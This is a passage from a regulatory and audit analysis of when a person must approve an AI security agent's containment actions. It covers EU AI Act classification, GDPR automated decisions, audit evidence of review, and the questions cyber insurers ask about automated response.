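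### When the agent can switch off physical equipment

The exclusion is harder to apply when an agent can disconnect machines that control pumps, valves or power lines. The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure* gives several examples of electricity systems, some on each side of the boundary. The table lists these along with the honeypot example from the guidelines.

| System | High-risk? | Basis for the answer |
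|---|---|---|
| Decoy that neutralises cyber threats in real time | No | It serves only cybersecurity |
| Monitor for a power grid's communication networks | No | It alerts security staff and runs independently of the systems that control the grid |
| Early warning of grid outages | No | It only informs operators, and a false warning causes no outage |
| Anomaly detection supporting decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports decisions about critical functions |

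The boundary is unclear even when no agent is involved. On the same page, the Commission puts another tool for detecting anomalies in grid data outside the category, because a human operator checks the anomalies and the tool only informs the decision. It is hard to see why supporting a shutdown decision is so different. The Commission may be weighing how critical the decision is, but it doesn't explain where it draws the line.

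Suppose a water company's agent detects an intruder on a pump controller and isolates the controller on its own. There is a decent case that the agent falls outside the high-risk category. Like the honeypot, it is meant to stop an intruder. The draft guidelines also exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, and an intruder is a third party.

The case for including this agent rests on the consequences of its mistakes. If it wrongly isolates a controller, a pump could be left without control, whereas a false outage warning from the grid monitor leaves the power on. The reasons for excluding the grid monitor don't apply here, because this agent doesn't wait for staff and acts directly on the equipment that runs the physical process. The safety functions in the Commission's draft include stopping operations from starting when behaviour is abnormal and triggering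 a safe stop in dangerous conditions. An agent that isolates a controller can come very close to doing either.

After the Commission published the draft, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also amended the definition of a safety component in July. According to its preamble, the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new one, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The definition still covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety. Article 6(1b), reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), likewise treats any AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

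Recital 55 is still in the Act, but a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it. If wrongly isolating an industrial controller could flood a street, a regulator would have a reasonable argument that Article 6(1b) applies regardless of the agent's purpose. That argument probably does not apply to an agent confined to office laptops. It is unclear whether it would succeed for an agent with authority over control equipment at a designated critical entity, and a provider would weaken its defence by advertising that its agent prevents physical damage.

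A vendor could not avoid high-risk classification by splitting the product, either. Under the draft, agents that coordinate through linked actions count as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A vendor that sells one agent to detect the intruder and another to trigger the safe stop should expect a regulator to assess the two together.

### When the agent locks out employees

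The cybersecurity exclusion applies only to the infrastructure category, not to the employment category, which is more likely to cover a security agent at an ordinary firm such as the bank. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the employment category includes systems intended to make decisions affecting the terms or termination of a working relationship, and systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

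Those words can cover an account lock. The European Commission's *Employment*, a companion page to the infrastructure examples, describes an online tutoring platform that scores its self-employed teachers. If a teacher's score stays below four out of five for three weeks in a row, the system suspends the account for a month, and continued low ratings lead to permanent deactivation. The Commission treats this as termination in substance, because the teacher can no longer give lessons. By contrast, a courier company's tool that tracks parcels and tells the responsible employee when one goes off its route is out of scope, because any monitoring of staff is incidental.

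The bank's agent looks more like the parcel tracker. It proposes disabling the administrator's account because an intruder may control it, and it does not assess how well the administrator works. Once the administrator proves their identity, there is no longer a reason to keep the account disabled.

A tool for catching dishonest insiders, by contrast, might give every employee a risk score based on their working hours, downloads and messages, lock out those who score highest, and send the scores to their managers. The purpose of such a tool is to evaluate workers' behaviour, even if its vendor classifies it as a security tool. The exemption in Article 6(3) would not apply because, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes, it excludes systems that profile people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour.

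If the insider tool is high-risk, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it, and must assign competent people to oversee it. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a tool sold for detecting stolen passwords does not become high-risk just because somebody could misuse it. But a firm that converts such a tool into a system for judging its staff may become the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties.

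### Draft guidance and later dates

The Commission's detailed guidelines on high-risk classification are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and scheduled the final version for the end of the year. The consultation was due to close on 23 June, but the Commission extended it to 23 July, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

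National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines. A provider of an agent for control equipment should therefore check whether the final text keeps the honeypot example and how the Commission reconciles it with the amended definition.

There is time to do so, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties:

- Systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, including infrastructure and employment, must comply from 2 December 2027.
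- Systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of them must comply from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors of security agents often replace models and add actions, so the exemption may not last long for a product that is still being updated. A firm that buys an insider-risk tool in 2027 should ask the vendor which updates it would consider significant.

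The technical standards that should explain how to comply are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. For now, providers have no finished European standard for showing that people can "effectively" oversee their agents.

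### Following Article 14 voluntarily

Firms can apply the high-risk standard to systems that don't have to meet it. In its draft, the Commission expects some firms to do this, and gives operational, cybersecurity, governance and liability reasons for buying products that meet the standard. A critical entity has its own reason to write the requirements into its purchasing documents routinely, because it can then obtain a compliant product without revealing to the vendor that its government has designated it as critical.

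The draft gives no figures for how many firms buy this way, so it is weak evidence that Article 14 is spreading beyond its legal scope. Such a spread is plausible, though, because a purchasing department that already has one set of AI clauses may find it easier to send them to every vendor than to classify each product.

Such a clause could be useful for a security agent. Asking for output that an analyst can interpret, and for a tested way to reverse an isolation, would improve most of the products now on sale. But a contract or an internal policy may paraphrase the Act's "human oversight" as "human approval", which would hold the bank to a stricter rule than the one it meant to copy.

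### When a lockout is an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to have software alone decide about them, whether or not it profiles them, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article protects individuals, so isolating the payments server does not fall under it, even if that delays thousands of payments. Disabling an account because an agent judged its owner's logins suspicious is more likely to.

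Whether a lock is significant depends largely on its effect on the person, which can differ even when the technical action is identical. An administrator who can't log in for twenty minutes loses some time but keeps their job and pay. A retail customer whose bank account stays locked over a long weekend may miss the rent. A freelancer who gets all their work through one platform loses income from the first hour. A lock that expires quickly, or that the owner can undo by proving their identity, is less likely to be significant. Defender's five-day limit on containing a user is short for a salaried employee on leave but long for someone paid by the job.

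The decision must also be *solely* automated. It clearly is when the agent disables the account and nobody sees the case until morning. If the analyst approves the lock at 02:18, the answer depends largely on whether the analyst decided anything. The article does not specify how much a person has to do. Counting any click as human involvement is hard to defend, because a firm could then escape the rule by paying someone to press a button.

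The Commission's employment examples suggest how a regulator might approach the question, although they concern classification under the AI Act. In one, a ride-hailing platform sets its drivers' pay by algorithm. People formally oversee the system, but in practice the algorithm alone determines pay, and appeals rarely change the outcome. In another, recruiters review background checks after software has sorted applicants by risk, but the software's output still heavily influences who advances. In both, the Commission considers how much the reviewers affect the results in practice, beyond their formal role. The examples are hypothetical, not enforcement decisions. Still, a bank would struggle to show that its human review was meaningful if the analyst had approved every lock the agent ever proposed.

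The exceptions in Article 22 allow a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis for an employer, since staff can seldom refuse freely. Authorisation by law looks more promising, because the GDPR's preamble mentions the security and reliability of a service among the purposes such a law may serve. The bank could cite DORA's permission for automatic isolation, but that permission concerns assets and provides no safeguards for a person whose account the bank has locked.

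The bank's best argument for automatically locking customers' accounts may be that doing so is necessary for the bank's contract with them. A bank has to keep their money safe, and a thief can empty an account before an analyst opens the alert. The argument weakens once the immediate danger has passed. It may be necessary to lock the account for an hour while somebody investigates, but not to leave it locked for a week because nobody has looked at the case. The EU was still negotiating changes to its data-protection rules in late 2026, so firms should check the current wording of Article 22 before relying on any of these exceptions.

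If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. They can exercise all three rights after the lock, so the agent could disable the administrator's account at 02:14 without approval, provided that the administrator can reach someone with the power to restore it. That person has to check that the caller isn't the intruder, but can also ask what the administrator was doing on the server, which the analyst who had five minutes to answer the agent's request probably had no chance to do.

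## What do auditors accept as evidence of approval?

The main audit standards require a firm to have procedures and follow them, but do not require a person to approve each containment action. Sign-off therefore becomes compulsory mainly when the firm writes it into its own procedures, and an auditor may then look for the approvals. A log entry is good evidence that somebody approved an action, but weak evidence that they reviewed it. The US regulator of company auditors took that position in 2013. The criteria for security audits contain no equivalent rule, though an auditor can still test for review.

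### How an audit tests a control

A control is a step a firm takes to limit a particular risk. A bank's control might read, "The analyst on duty approves the isolation of any server before the automated agent carries it out." To test it, an auditor obtains a list of every event the written control should have covered, called the population. The auditor draws a sample from that list, looks for evidence of approval for each item, and counts any item without it as a deviation.

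*AS 2201* is the standard for auditing a US-listed company's controls over financial reporting. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms that do those audits. The standard separates a control's design from its operation. A control is well designed if it would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence follow it as written. It operates effectively if such people do follow it. The bank's rule could fail on design despite a perfect log, for example because it has no provision for an analyst who doesn't answer. A well-designed rule could still fail in operation because the night shift ignores it.

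When a bank buys its monitoring from a managed detection and response (MDR) firm and asks for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a service provider's controls, the type of report matters. The AICPA, the US accountants' institute, sets the criteria. According to its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a type 2 report gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. A type 1 report does neither. It may show the bank that its provider has a good approval rule, but not whether anyone followed it.

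AS 2201 also ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table applies them, weakest first, to the analyst's approval at 02:18.

| Test | What the auditor would do | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the analyst how they handle requests | The analyst's own account |
| Observation | Watch an analyst handle a request | How analysts work while an auditor watches |
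| Inspection | Read the log entry and any case notes | That the approval exists, and any reasons on file |
| Re-performance | Work through the same evidence again and compare the decisions | Whether the evidence supported isolating the server |

Under the standard, inquiry alone is never enough. Re-performance is the only one of the four methods that directly tests the decision, and it is possible only if the bank has kept the evidence as it stood at 02:18. If the bank has kept only the approval and the agent's summary, an auditor six months later can inspect the sign-off but cannot repeat the review.

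### Which approvals the standards require

SOC 2 deals with containment and change approval in separate criteria, much as DORA does. Criterion CC7.4 requires the firm to respond to incidents through a defined programme to understand, contain and remedy them. The accompanying "points of focus", which describe what a good control looks like, mention assigned roles, containment procedures and a suitable time frame, but not approval of individual actions. Under CC7.3, the people who manage the security programme should review detected events, but they could do so the next morning.

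Criterion CC8.1 requires the firm to authorise, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. One point of focus puts approval before implementation. Another calls for a process for approving emergency changes but doesn't specify whether approval may follow the change, so the firm has to decide that in its own process.

As under DORA, it is debatable whether isolating a server is a "change". Under CC8.1, the AICPA lists changes needed to *remediate* an incident, which suggests that a permanent fix must go through change management but the containment before it need not. Pre-authorisation fits the criteria easily. The rule that lets an agent isolate laptops is part of the firm's procedures, so the firm approves the rule under CC8.1, and each later isolation carries out the incident response programme under CC7.4.

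The AICPA states that using the criteria doesn't require assessing every point of focus, and that a firm can adapt points that don't suit it. EY (2022) reported that the AICPA revised the points in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged. Under the revised points, nobody should be able to approve or test their own change, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*.

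ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, leaves more of the approval process to the firm. Its annex of controls calls for firms to follow documented procedures when responding to incidents, manage changes through a set procedure and separate conflicting duties. It neither requires a person to approve each containment action nor rules out pre-authorised actions. Auditors check whether the firm follows its own documents, so a sign-off rule the firm wrote for itself becomes binding, as it can under NIS2.

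Financial-reporting audits have a narrower purpose. AS 2201 would apply to the bank only if it had securities listed in the United States, and even then the auditor tests only controls that address a risk of material misstatement in the accounts. Isolating one server will seldom matter to that risk. Control over who may change the systems that produce the accounts matters much more, so an agent with permission to alter those systems could come within the audit. The standard does not require a person to approve each such action. Under it, an automated control would normally be lower-risk than one that depends on an individual, if the general controls over the technology work.

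That expectation fits a scripted playbook, which treats identical inputs identically, better than it fits a security agent. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) describes generative AI as probabilistic, sometimes confidently wrong, and liable to change when a vendor updates the model. An auditor who tested the agent in March therefore has limited evidence about how it behaves in September. The paper comes from COSO, a joint body of five US accounting and audit associations, and COSO's 2013 internal control framework underlies the SOC 2 criteria.

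### The pull towards automatic response

Some standards push firms to act without waiting for approval. The most detailed are in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes for federal systems and that many private firms also use. NIST groups the controls into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and lets organisations add optional controls.

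Several of its controls call for software to respond by itself:

- SI-7(5), in the high baseline, requires an automatic response when software detects unauthorised changes to critical files. Reversing the changes, halting the system or triggering an alert would all qualify, according to the copy in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*.
- SI-4(7) requires the system to notify named staff of suspicious events and take the least disruptive action that will end them (myctrl.tools' *SI-4(7) Automated Response To Suspicious Events*).
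- IR-4(5) calls for a configurable ability to disable a whole system automatically after specified security violations (myctrl.tools' *IR-4(5) Automatic Disabling Of System*).

These controls require less automatic action than their titles suggest. An alert satisfies SI-7(5), and NIST counts a request for a human response among the "least-disruptive actions" in SI-4(7), so a bank could meet both with an agent that only asks the analyst what to do. NIST also tells organisations to consider whether automatic disabling would conflict with keeping their operations running. NIST Mapper's *IR-4*, a third-party index, shows IR-4(5) in none of the baselines, but it lists a milder control on automated incident handling in the moderate and high baselines.

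Under NIST's control catalogue, a firm needs someone's approval to send a server out for repair but not to cut it off from the network. The maintenance controls require an organisation to approve all maintenance activities, and to explicitly approve the removal of equipment for repair elsewhere. For incident response, designated people must review and approve the *plan*. When classified or sensitive information ends up on the wrong system, the organisation must isolate that system, and the control includes no approval step.

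SOC 2 creates similar but weaker pressure, because its points of focus on recovery include testing plans against scenarios in which key people are unavailable. An approval procedure that depends on one analyst is an obvious candidate for such a test.

### What 25 clean samples prove

Suppose the bank's agent carried out 4,000 containment actions last year, and the bank required an approval for each. An auditor picks 25 at random and finds an approval for every one.

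If a share *p* of all the actions had no approval, the chance that 25 random picks would all have one is (1 − *p*)^25. The auditor wants the largest *p* that is still compatible with the clean sample at 95% confidence, so sets that chance equal to 5% and solves:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

If an auditor samples 25 of 4,000 actions and finds an approval for each, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 11.3% of the 4,000, or roughly 450 actions, lacked one. This is an upper limit, and the true figure may well be zero.

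A larger sample lowers the limit slowly. The limit is about 4.9% with 60 items that all have approval, and reaching 1% takes 299. If one of the 25 has no approval, the limit rises to about 17.6%. The auditor doesn't have to fail the control for that, because under AS 2201 a control can be effective without operating perfectly every time, but does have to consider what the deviation means and how much more evidence to collect.

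This arithmetic estimates how often approvals are missing, not whether they were right. If analysts approved all 4,000 actions without reading them, and 400 of those actions cut off a healthy machine, every item in the sample would still have an approval. The auditor would report zero deviations out of 25 and calculate the same 11.3% as if the analysts had studied every case. Checking all 4,000 entries would remove the uncertainty about missing approvals but reveal none of the 400 mistakes.

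If 10% of the actions were wrong, an auditor who re-performed the review of 25 sampled actions, and could recognise a wrong one, would find at least one mistake about 93% of the time. If only 2% were wrong, or 80 healthy machines cut off in a year, the auditor would find no mistake in about 60% of such samples.

The list an auditor samples from can hide problems too. If it is a list of approvals, actions that bypassed the approval step can never appear in the sample. The list has to come from the software that carried out the actions. Even that list omits the request that passed from one approver to the next until it expired at 05:14, because no action followed. To find it, the auditor would need a list of all requests, including expired and refused ones.

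### A signature is weak evidence of review

The PCAOB addressed the gap between signing and reviewing in Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 (October 2013). The alert concerns "management review controls", in which a manager compares figures with expectations and looks into large differences. The Center for Audit Quality, an association for US audit firms, summarised the alert for its members. Its *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013) states that checking that a review was signed off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective.

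Auditors have to examine the work behind the signature, and asking managers whether they did a proper review is not sufficient. Auditors typically look at evidence of the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate significant differences, and at the conclusions the reviewer reached. They also evaluate the reviewer's competence and authority, how often the review takes place, and the information the reviewer used. If that information comes from a computer system, they also test the controls over its accuracy and completeness.

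Auditors also consider how precise the control is, based on how far it groups items together and what triggers an investigation. A reviewer who looks at one total for the whole company will miss errors that someone checking each branch would catch.

An auditor who applied the same approach to the bank would ask much harder questions than whether an approval exists: what the analyst expected the payments server to be doing at 02:14, which of the agent's findings departed from that, and how the analyst ruled out routine maintenance. An analyst who selected six pending isolations and approved them together would have reviewed them less precisely than one who opened each case. The agent's summary would also count as system-generated information, so somebody would have to test its accuracy.

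The PCAOB's concern about review controls lasted for years. CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016) still told auditors to concentrate on controls with a review element. The PCAOB saw some improvement in its 2018 inspections but kept review controls as a focus for 2019, according to Compliance Week's *All Management Review Controls articles*. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that companies complained about how much supporting detail auditors and inspectors wanted, and that opinions varied widely on how detailed a review had to be.

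The SOC 2 criteria on incident response and change management contain nothing comparable. They describe the processes a firm should have, and auditors' own checklists tend to follow them. *Common Criteria 8.1*, a guide from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, asks whether the firm has a process to approve changes before implementing them and a process for emergency changes. A firm could truthfully answer yes to both even if its approvers never read what they approve. A SOC 2 auditor can go further, and a customer can check whether the auditor did so in a type 2 report's description of tests. If the description reads "Inspected a sample of tickets for approval", the auditor tested the sign-off. Testing the review as well would involve examining what the approver looked at or working through the decision again.

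There are reasonable arguments against applying the stricter approach to every security action. If an analyst took ten minutes to document each of 4,000 actions, the work would take about 670 hours a year, much of it on laptops that the bank could have released with one click. Requiring the explanation before the action could also give an intruder more time. It makes more sense to expect this evidence only for actions that can stop payments, and to let the analyst write up the reasons after the server is off the network.

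### When the agent writes the case for its own request

Segregation of duties is meant to stop one person from making a mistake or committing a fraud that nobody else could notice. The bank's arrangement looks acceptable on paper because the requester and the approver are different, even if they would not count as independent functions under DORA. The agent requests the isolation, the analyst approves it, and the agent carries it out.

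The bank has separated the roles of requester and approver, but the analyst still decides on the basis of a summary that the requesting agent wrote. If the agent has mistaken an administrator's maintenance work for an intrusion, its summary will probably contain the same mistake, and an analyst who reads nothing else has little basis for refusing.

COSO wrote its guidance for financial reporting, but it offers a useful test of whether a firm is relying on AI. In its example, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents. The firm is relying on the AI if a manager approves the entries using only the system's output, but not if the system only suggests matches and the person responsible repeats the matching for all the items or a sample and documents the result.

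By that test, an analyst who approves an isolation from the agent's summary alone is relying on the agent. COSO allows this but expects more evidence for it: the prompt, configuration and model version, a clear rationale for the sampling, a record of how the firm resolved exceptions, and enough retained material to show that the control worked. If the bank's analyst adds no independent check, the agent's judgement is the control that protects the payments server, and the auditor should test how often the agent is right.

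Adding a second agent as a checker may help less than it appears. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a chain of agents can merge previously separate roles into a single process. If the agents share a model, one flaw can affect all of them, whereas a team of people brings different perspectives. COSO suggests comparing results across independent models or against a fixed algorithm, which at least reduces the chance that the checker repeats the first agent's error.

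An easier remedy is to give the analyst one source that the agent did not write, which in the running example could be the endpoint software's original alert or the maintenance calendar. Checking whether the administrator had booked work on the server that night takes under a minute and could reveal the most likely innocent explanation. The analyst should then record what they checked, because otherwise an auditor can't distinguish this approval from one based on the summary.

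COSO also recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its output. For example, an analyst with a long queue should not be able to shorten it by lowering the agent's confidence threshold. KPMG warns that shared service accounts for agents weaken the audit trail, which is another reason, besides DORA, to give each agent its own identity.

### Guidance on agents from 2025 and 2026

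Guidance specific to agents is recent and mostly advisory. COSO's February 2026 publication covers agents that carry out tasks with minimal human input. COSO recommends human involvement in proportion to the risk, taking into account how fast harm could spread and how hard an error would be to detect, but does not require approval for every action.

One of its examples resembles pre-authorised containment. An agent posts accounting reconciliations by itself only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. It sends everything else to a queue, with enough context for a person to review it. Changing the threshold requires approval from several parties, logged evidence and new sampling to confirm that the agent is still accurate. The same scheme would suit a bank that treats workstations and payments servers differently. The bank would reserve its most formal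 approvals for changes to the threshold.

COSO describes the aim of the documentation as "traceability, not paperwork". Beyond logging approvals, the records should show what someone evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, without cancelling the efficiency that the firm bought the AI for. The COSO publication has limited authority, however. According to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap*, it is neither a formal control framework nor an update to COSO's 2013 framework, and firms should tailor it to their circumstances.

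For now, an auditor who wants to apply NIST controls to a security agent has to adapt the general catalogue, because NIST is still preparing its versions for AI, including one for single agents and systems of several agents. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), an outline from January, puts the volume on agents last in the planned order of release and gives 2027 as the expected completion date for the series. NIST renamed the project in October, after an executive order told federal bodies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (NIST, 2026), then offered a concept paper and the outline on predictive AI, but no draft on agents.

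Audit reports on vendors may not fill the gap either. KPMG cautions that standard SOC 1 reports, which cover a provider's controls relevant to its customers' financial reporting, may not address all the risks of agents embedded in the provider's software. It also expects these reports to depend increasingly on controls that the customer's staff must perform. An MDR firm's SOC 2 report could depend on such controls too. The bank should read any description of them closely, because the vendor's auditor may have judged the agent well controlled on the assumption that the bank's own analyst reviews each request.

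## What do cyber insurers ask about response before they offer cover?

Cyber insurers ask whether a firm can stop an intruder quickly at any hour, but they rarely ask whether a person approves containment. Only one of the questions on monitoring and response in nine application forms from six insurers concerns consent, and that insurer seems to treat a consent requirement as something the applicant should explain. Underwriting, an insurer's assessment of an applicant before it offers cover and sets a price, therefore mildly encourages firms to isolate machines automatically, or at least to let the people on duty isolate a machine themselves. It also gives firms a reason to keep evidence of how their software is set up, because they can lose the whole policy over a false answer.

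### From application to price

A firm that wants cover fills in an application form, usually with help from a broker, who takes it to insurers and negotiates the terms. Several insurers add a longer supplement on ransomware. Insurers rely heavily on the answers because they have little historical data for calculating the risk of an attack.

Some insurers also check an applicant's security from outside. Anyone who signs Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Proposal* (2026), a UK form, agrees to "non-intrusive scans" of their internet-facing systems for common vulnerabilities. AIG's *Ransomware*, a brochure for policyholders, describes security ratings that BitSight compiles from freely accessible data. A scan can find an unpatched web server, but it can't show whether the bank's agent isolates a payments server at once or waits for the analyst, because that is a setting inside the bank's software.

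The insurer mostly has to take the bank's word on that point, though this may change. Sophos (2026) announced a partnership with Spektrum Labs that gives insurers more information about Sophos' MDR customers than an application would. If that information included the response mode, an insurer could see which customers let Sophos act alone and which require written authorisation.

The insurer then declines to cover the firm or offers it a price, a payout limit and a retention (the part of each claim the firm pays itself). The forms don't show how much any one answer changes these terms.

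### What nine forms ask

Three of the nine forms date from 2026: Tokio Marine HCC's proposal, At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Application*, and its *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application*, a version for technology companies. Four are ransomware supplements: At-Bay's *Ransomware Supplemental Application* (2024), one from AXIS (2023), Beazley's *Ransomware Supplemental* (2022) and AIG's *Cyber Insurance* (March 2022). The other two are Chubb's long form for Ireland (2022) and Beazley's undated *Cyber Insurance Application £/€ 250M+*, for larger firms in the UK and elsewhere.

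| Form | Round-the-clock monitoring | Automatic containment or blocking | Authority to act | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokio Marine HCC, 2026 | – | Yes | – | – |
| At-Bay, main form, 2026 | Yes | – | – | – |
| At-Bay, technology firms, 2026 | Yes | – | – | – |
| At-Bay, ransomware, 2024 | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| AXIS, ransomware, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beazley, ransomware, 2022 | Yes | – | Yes | – |
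| AIG, ransomware, 2022 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Chubb, Ireland, 2022 | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Beazley, larger firms, undated | Yes | – | – | – |

Eight of the nine forms include a question about round-the-clock monitoring. Each of the six insurers also asks, on at least one of its forms, either whether software acts against threats automatically or whether the people watching it are allowed to act. The questions are fairly consistent across this small sample of published forms, but underwriters can ask others by email or in meetings.

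Tokio Marine HCC pushes hardest for automation, asking whether the applicant's EDR tool is "configured to automatically contain threats for all endpoint activity across your enterprise". Chubb asks, "Is this tool configured to automatically isolate or block activity?" AIG includes one checkbox for an EDR tool that, among other functions, removes or contains threats automatically, and another for tools that block suspected malware instead of just reporting it. AXIS asks whether the tool is "tuned to block threats", and a firm could answer yes without ever isolating a machine.

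An earlier US form, Tokio Marine HCC's *NetGuard Plus Cyber Liability Insurance*, asks only for EDR with central monitoring and logging. That form is for a different product in a different country, so the difference is not good evidence of a trend. At-Bay's forms of June 2026 don't mention automatic containment. At-Bay asks which EDR product the applicant uses and, as an optional question, whether anyone manages it around the clock.

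Questions about authority are easier to reconcile with sign-off. Beazley and AXIS want someone awake with the power to act, and that person can also approve each action. Beazley asks whether the applicant's security operations centre has the "authority and ability to remediate security events", giving remote isolation of machines as an example. AXIS has one box for staff who can take corrective action when an alert arrives and another for a centre with "eyes on glass" at all hours. The bank could truthfully answer yes to both insurers if its night analyst has to approve each isolation, because the analyst works in the operations centre. It would have more trouble doing so if the approval had to come from a payments manager asleep at home.

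### Response times and their averages

Only AIG and AXIS ask how fast the applicant responds. AXIS asks for the expected time to respond to an intrusion, in hours and minutes, and any response time set in the contract with an outside monitoring firm. AIG asks for the average time to triage and contain incidents on workstations in the last quarter, with answer choices from under 30 minutes to over three days.

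An average can hide the delays that approval causes. Suppose the bank had 100 workstation incidents in a quarter. Its software contained 95 of them in two minutes each, and the other five waited three hours for someone to approve containment. The average is (95 × 2 + 5 × 180) / 100, or 10.9 minutes, so the bank would choose AIG's fastest answer. If nobody had approved those five requests and the machines had stayed connected, the bank might leave them out of the calculation, and its average would fall to two minutes. AIG's question also excludes servers, where firms are most likely to require approval.

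### The one question about consent

In its ransomware supplement, At-Bay asks applicants with an MDR product whether they allow the provider to intervene or require "prior consent". Applicants can answer only yes or no, and must give details if they answer no. This suggests At-Bay regards intervention without prior consent as the normal arrangement.

The question is badly drafted, because a firm that requires consent could tick yes to its second half. A bank with such a rule should describe it in a separate note, which would count as part of the application because At-Bay's main form includes all accompanying written material. The question also concerns an outside provider. None of the nine forms includes a monitoring or response question about whether a person has to approve containment by the applicant's own software.

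Insurers also ask about human approval for actions other than containment. At-Bay asks whether two employees must authorise and verify any transfer over $25,000. Tokio Marine HCC asks about written authorisation and separation of authority for wire transfers. AIG asks whether administrators need approval before they receive high-level access. A fraudulent payment may never be recovered, so waiting for a second opinion does little harm by comparison. When an intruder is already on the network, waiting can increase the damage.

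None of the forms' questions on response cover how often the software isolates a healthy machine by mistake or how quickly staff can release it. Tokio Marine HCC's form comes closest, in its questions about past losses. Applicants must disclose any unscheduled network outage of more than four hours in the last three years, whatever the cause, apart from weather and routine interruptions. If the bank's agent had wrongly cut off the payments server until morning, the bank would have to consider whether it had to disclose this.

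### What a false answer can cost

In April 2022 the US insurer Travelers issued a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The policy was worth $1 million, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Carrier Management (2022) reported that ICS's chief executive had signed the application. In May ransomware hit ICS, apparently for the second time in two years.

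ICS had allegedly told Travelers that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires proof of identity beyond a password. After the attack, Travelers found that ICS used MFA only for its firewall and not for its server or other digital assets, according to Browne Jacobson's *Multifactor authentication*. On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as though it had never existed. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Health Care* (2022) summarises the filing, in which Travelers argued that it would not have offered the policy if it had known how little MFA ICS used.

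No judge ruled on that argument, so the case sets no rule about how wrong an answer has to be to void the policy. In late August the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, and ICS gave up cover for all past, present and future claims (Insurance Journal, 2022). The case shows that an insurer will go to court over a single control, and that a client may give in within two months. Travelers' *CyberRisk Applications and Forms* lists a separate supplement on MFA.

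The bank could easily make a similar mistake about containment. If its agent isolates laptops automatically but waits for approval before isolating servers, someone who knows about the laptops might answer yes to Tokio Marine HCC's question. The question covers the whole enterprise, so the accurate answer is no, with an explanation in the comments box. Sophos customers in Collaborate mode should be just as careful, because they have bought a response service but have not authorised it to act without their approval.

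At-Bay and AIG both state on their forms that misrepresentation is grounds for rescission. AIG's clause is limited to a "material fact"; At-Bay's is not, although the governing law may add that limit. In the UK, Beazley reminds applicants on its form for larger firms that they have a duty of fair presentation under the Insurance Act 2015. They must disclose every material matter that they know or ought to know, or give the insurer enough information to prompt further enquiries. A UK firm that takes hours to approve the containment of critical servers should probably disclose that delay even if the insurer doesn't ask about it.

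The person who signs the application often does not work directly with the security settings. At-Bay requires a senior officer to sign after "reasonable inquiry". AIG wants the people responsible for security to complete the form or help with it. An applicant that outsources security must check its answers with the provider, and a blank response counts as a no.

The officer has good reason to ask for proof before signing. For containment, that could be a dated export of the response settings, a list of the devices and accounts exempt from automatic action, and the provider's written confirmation of what it may do alone. The bank should keep these records with the signed form. An approval log wouldn't replace them, because it shows what happened to individual requests, not which machines the software was allowed to isolate on the day the officer signed.

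### The loss data behind the questions

The forms suggest that insurers believe quick response reduces losses. The published figures also suggest that it does, but they are weaker evidence than they appear.

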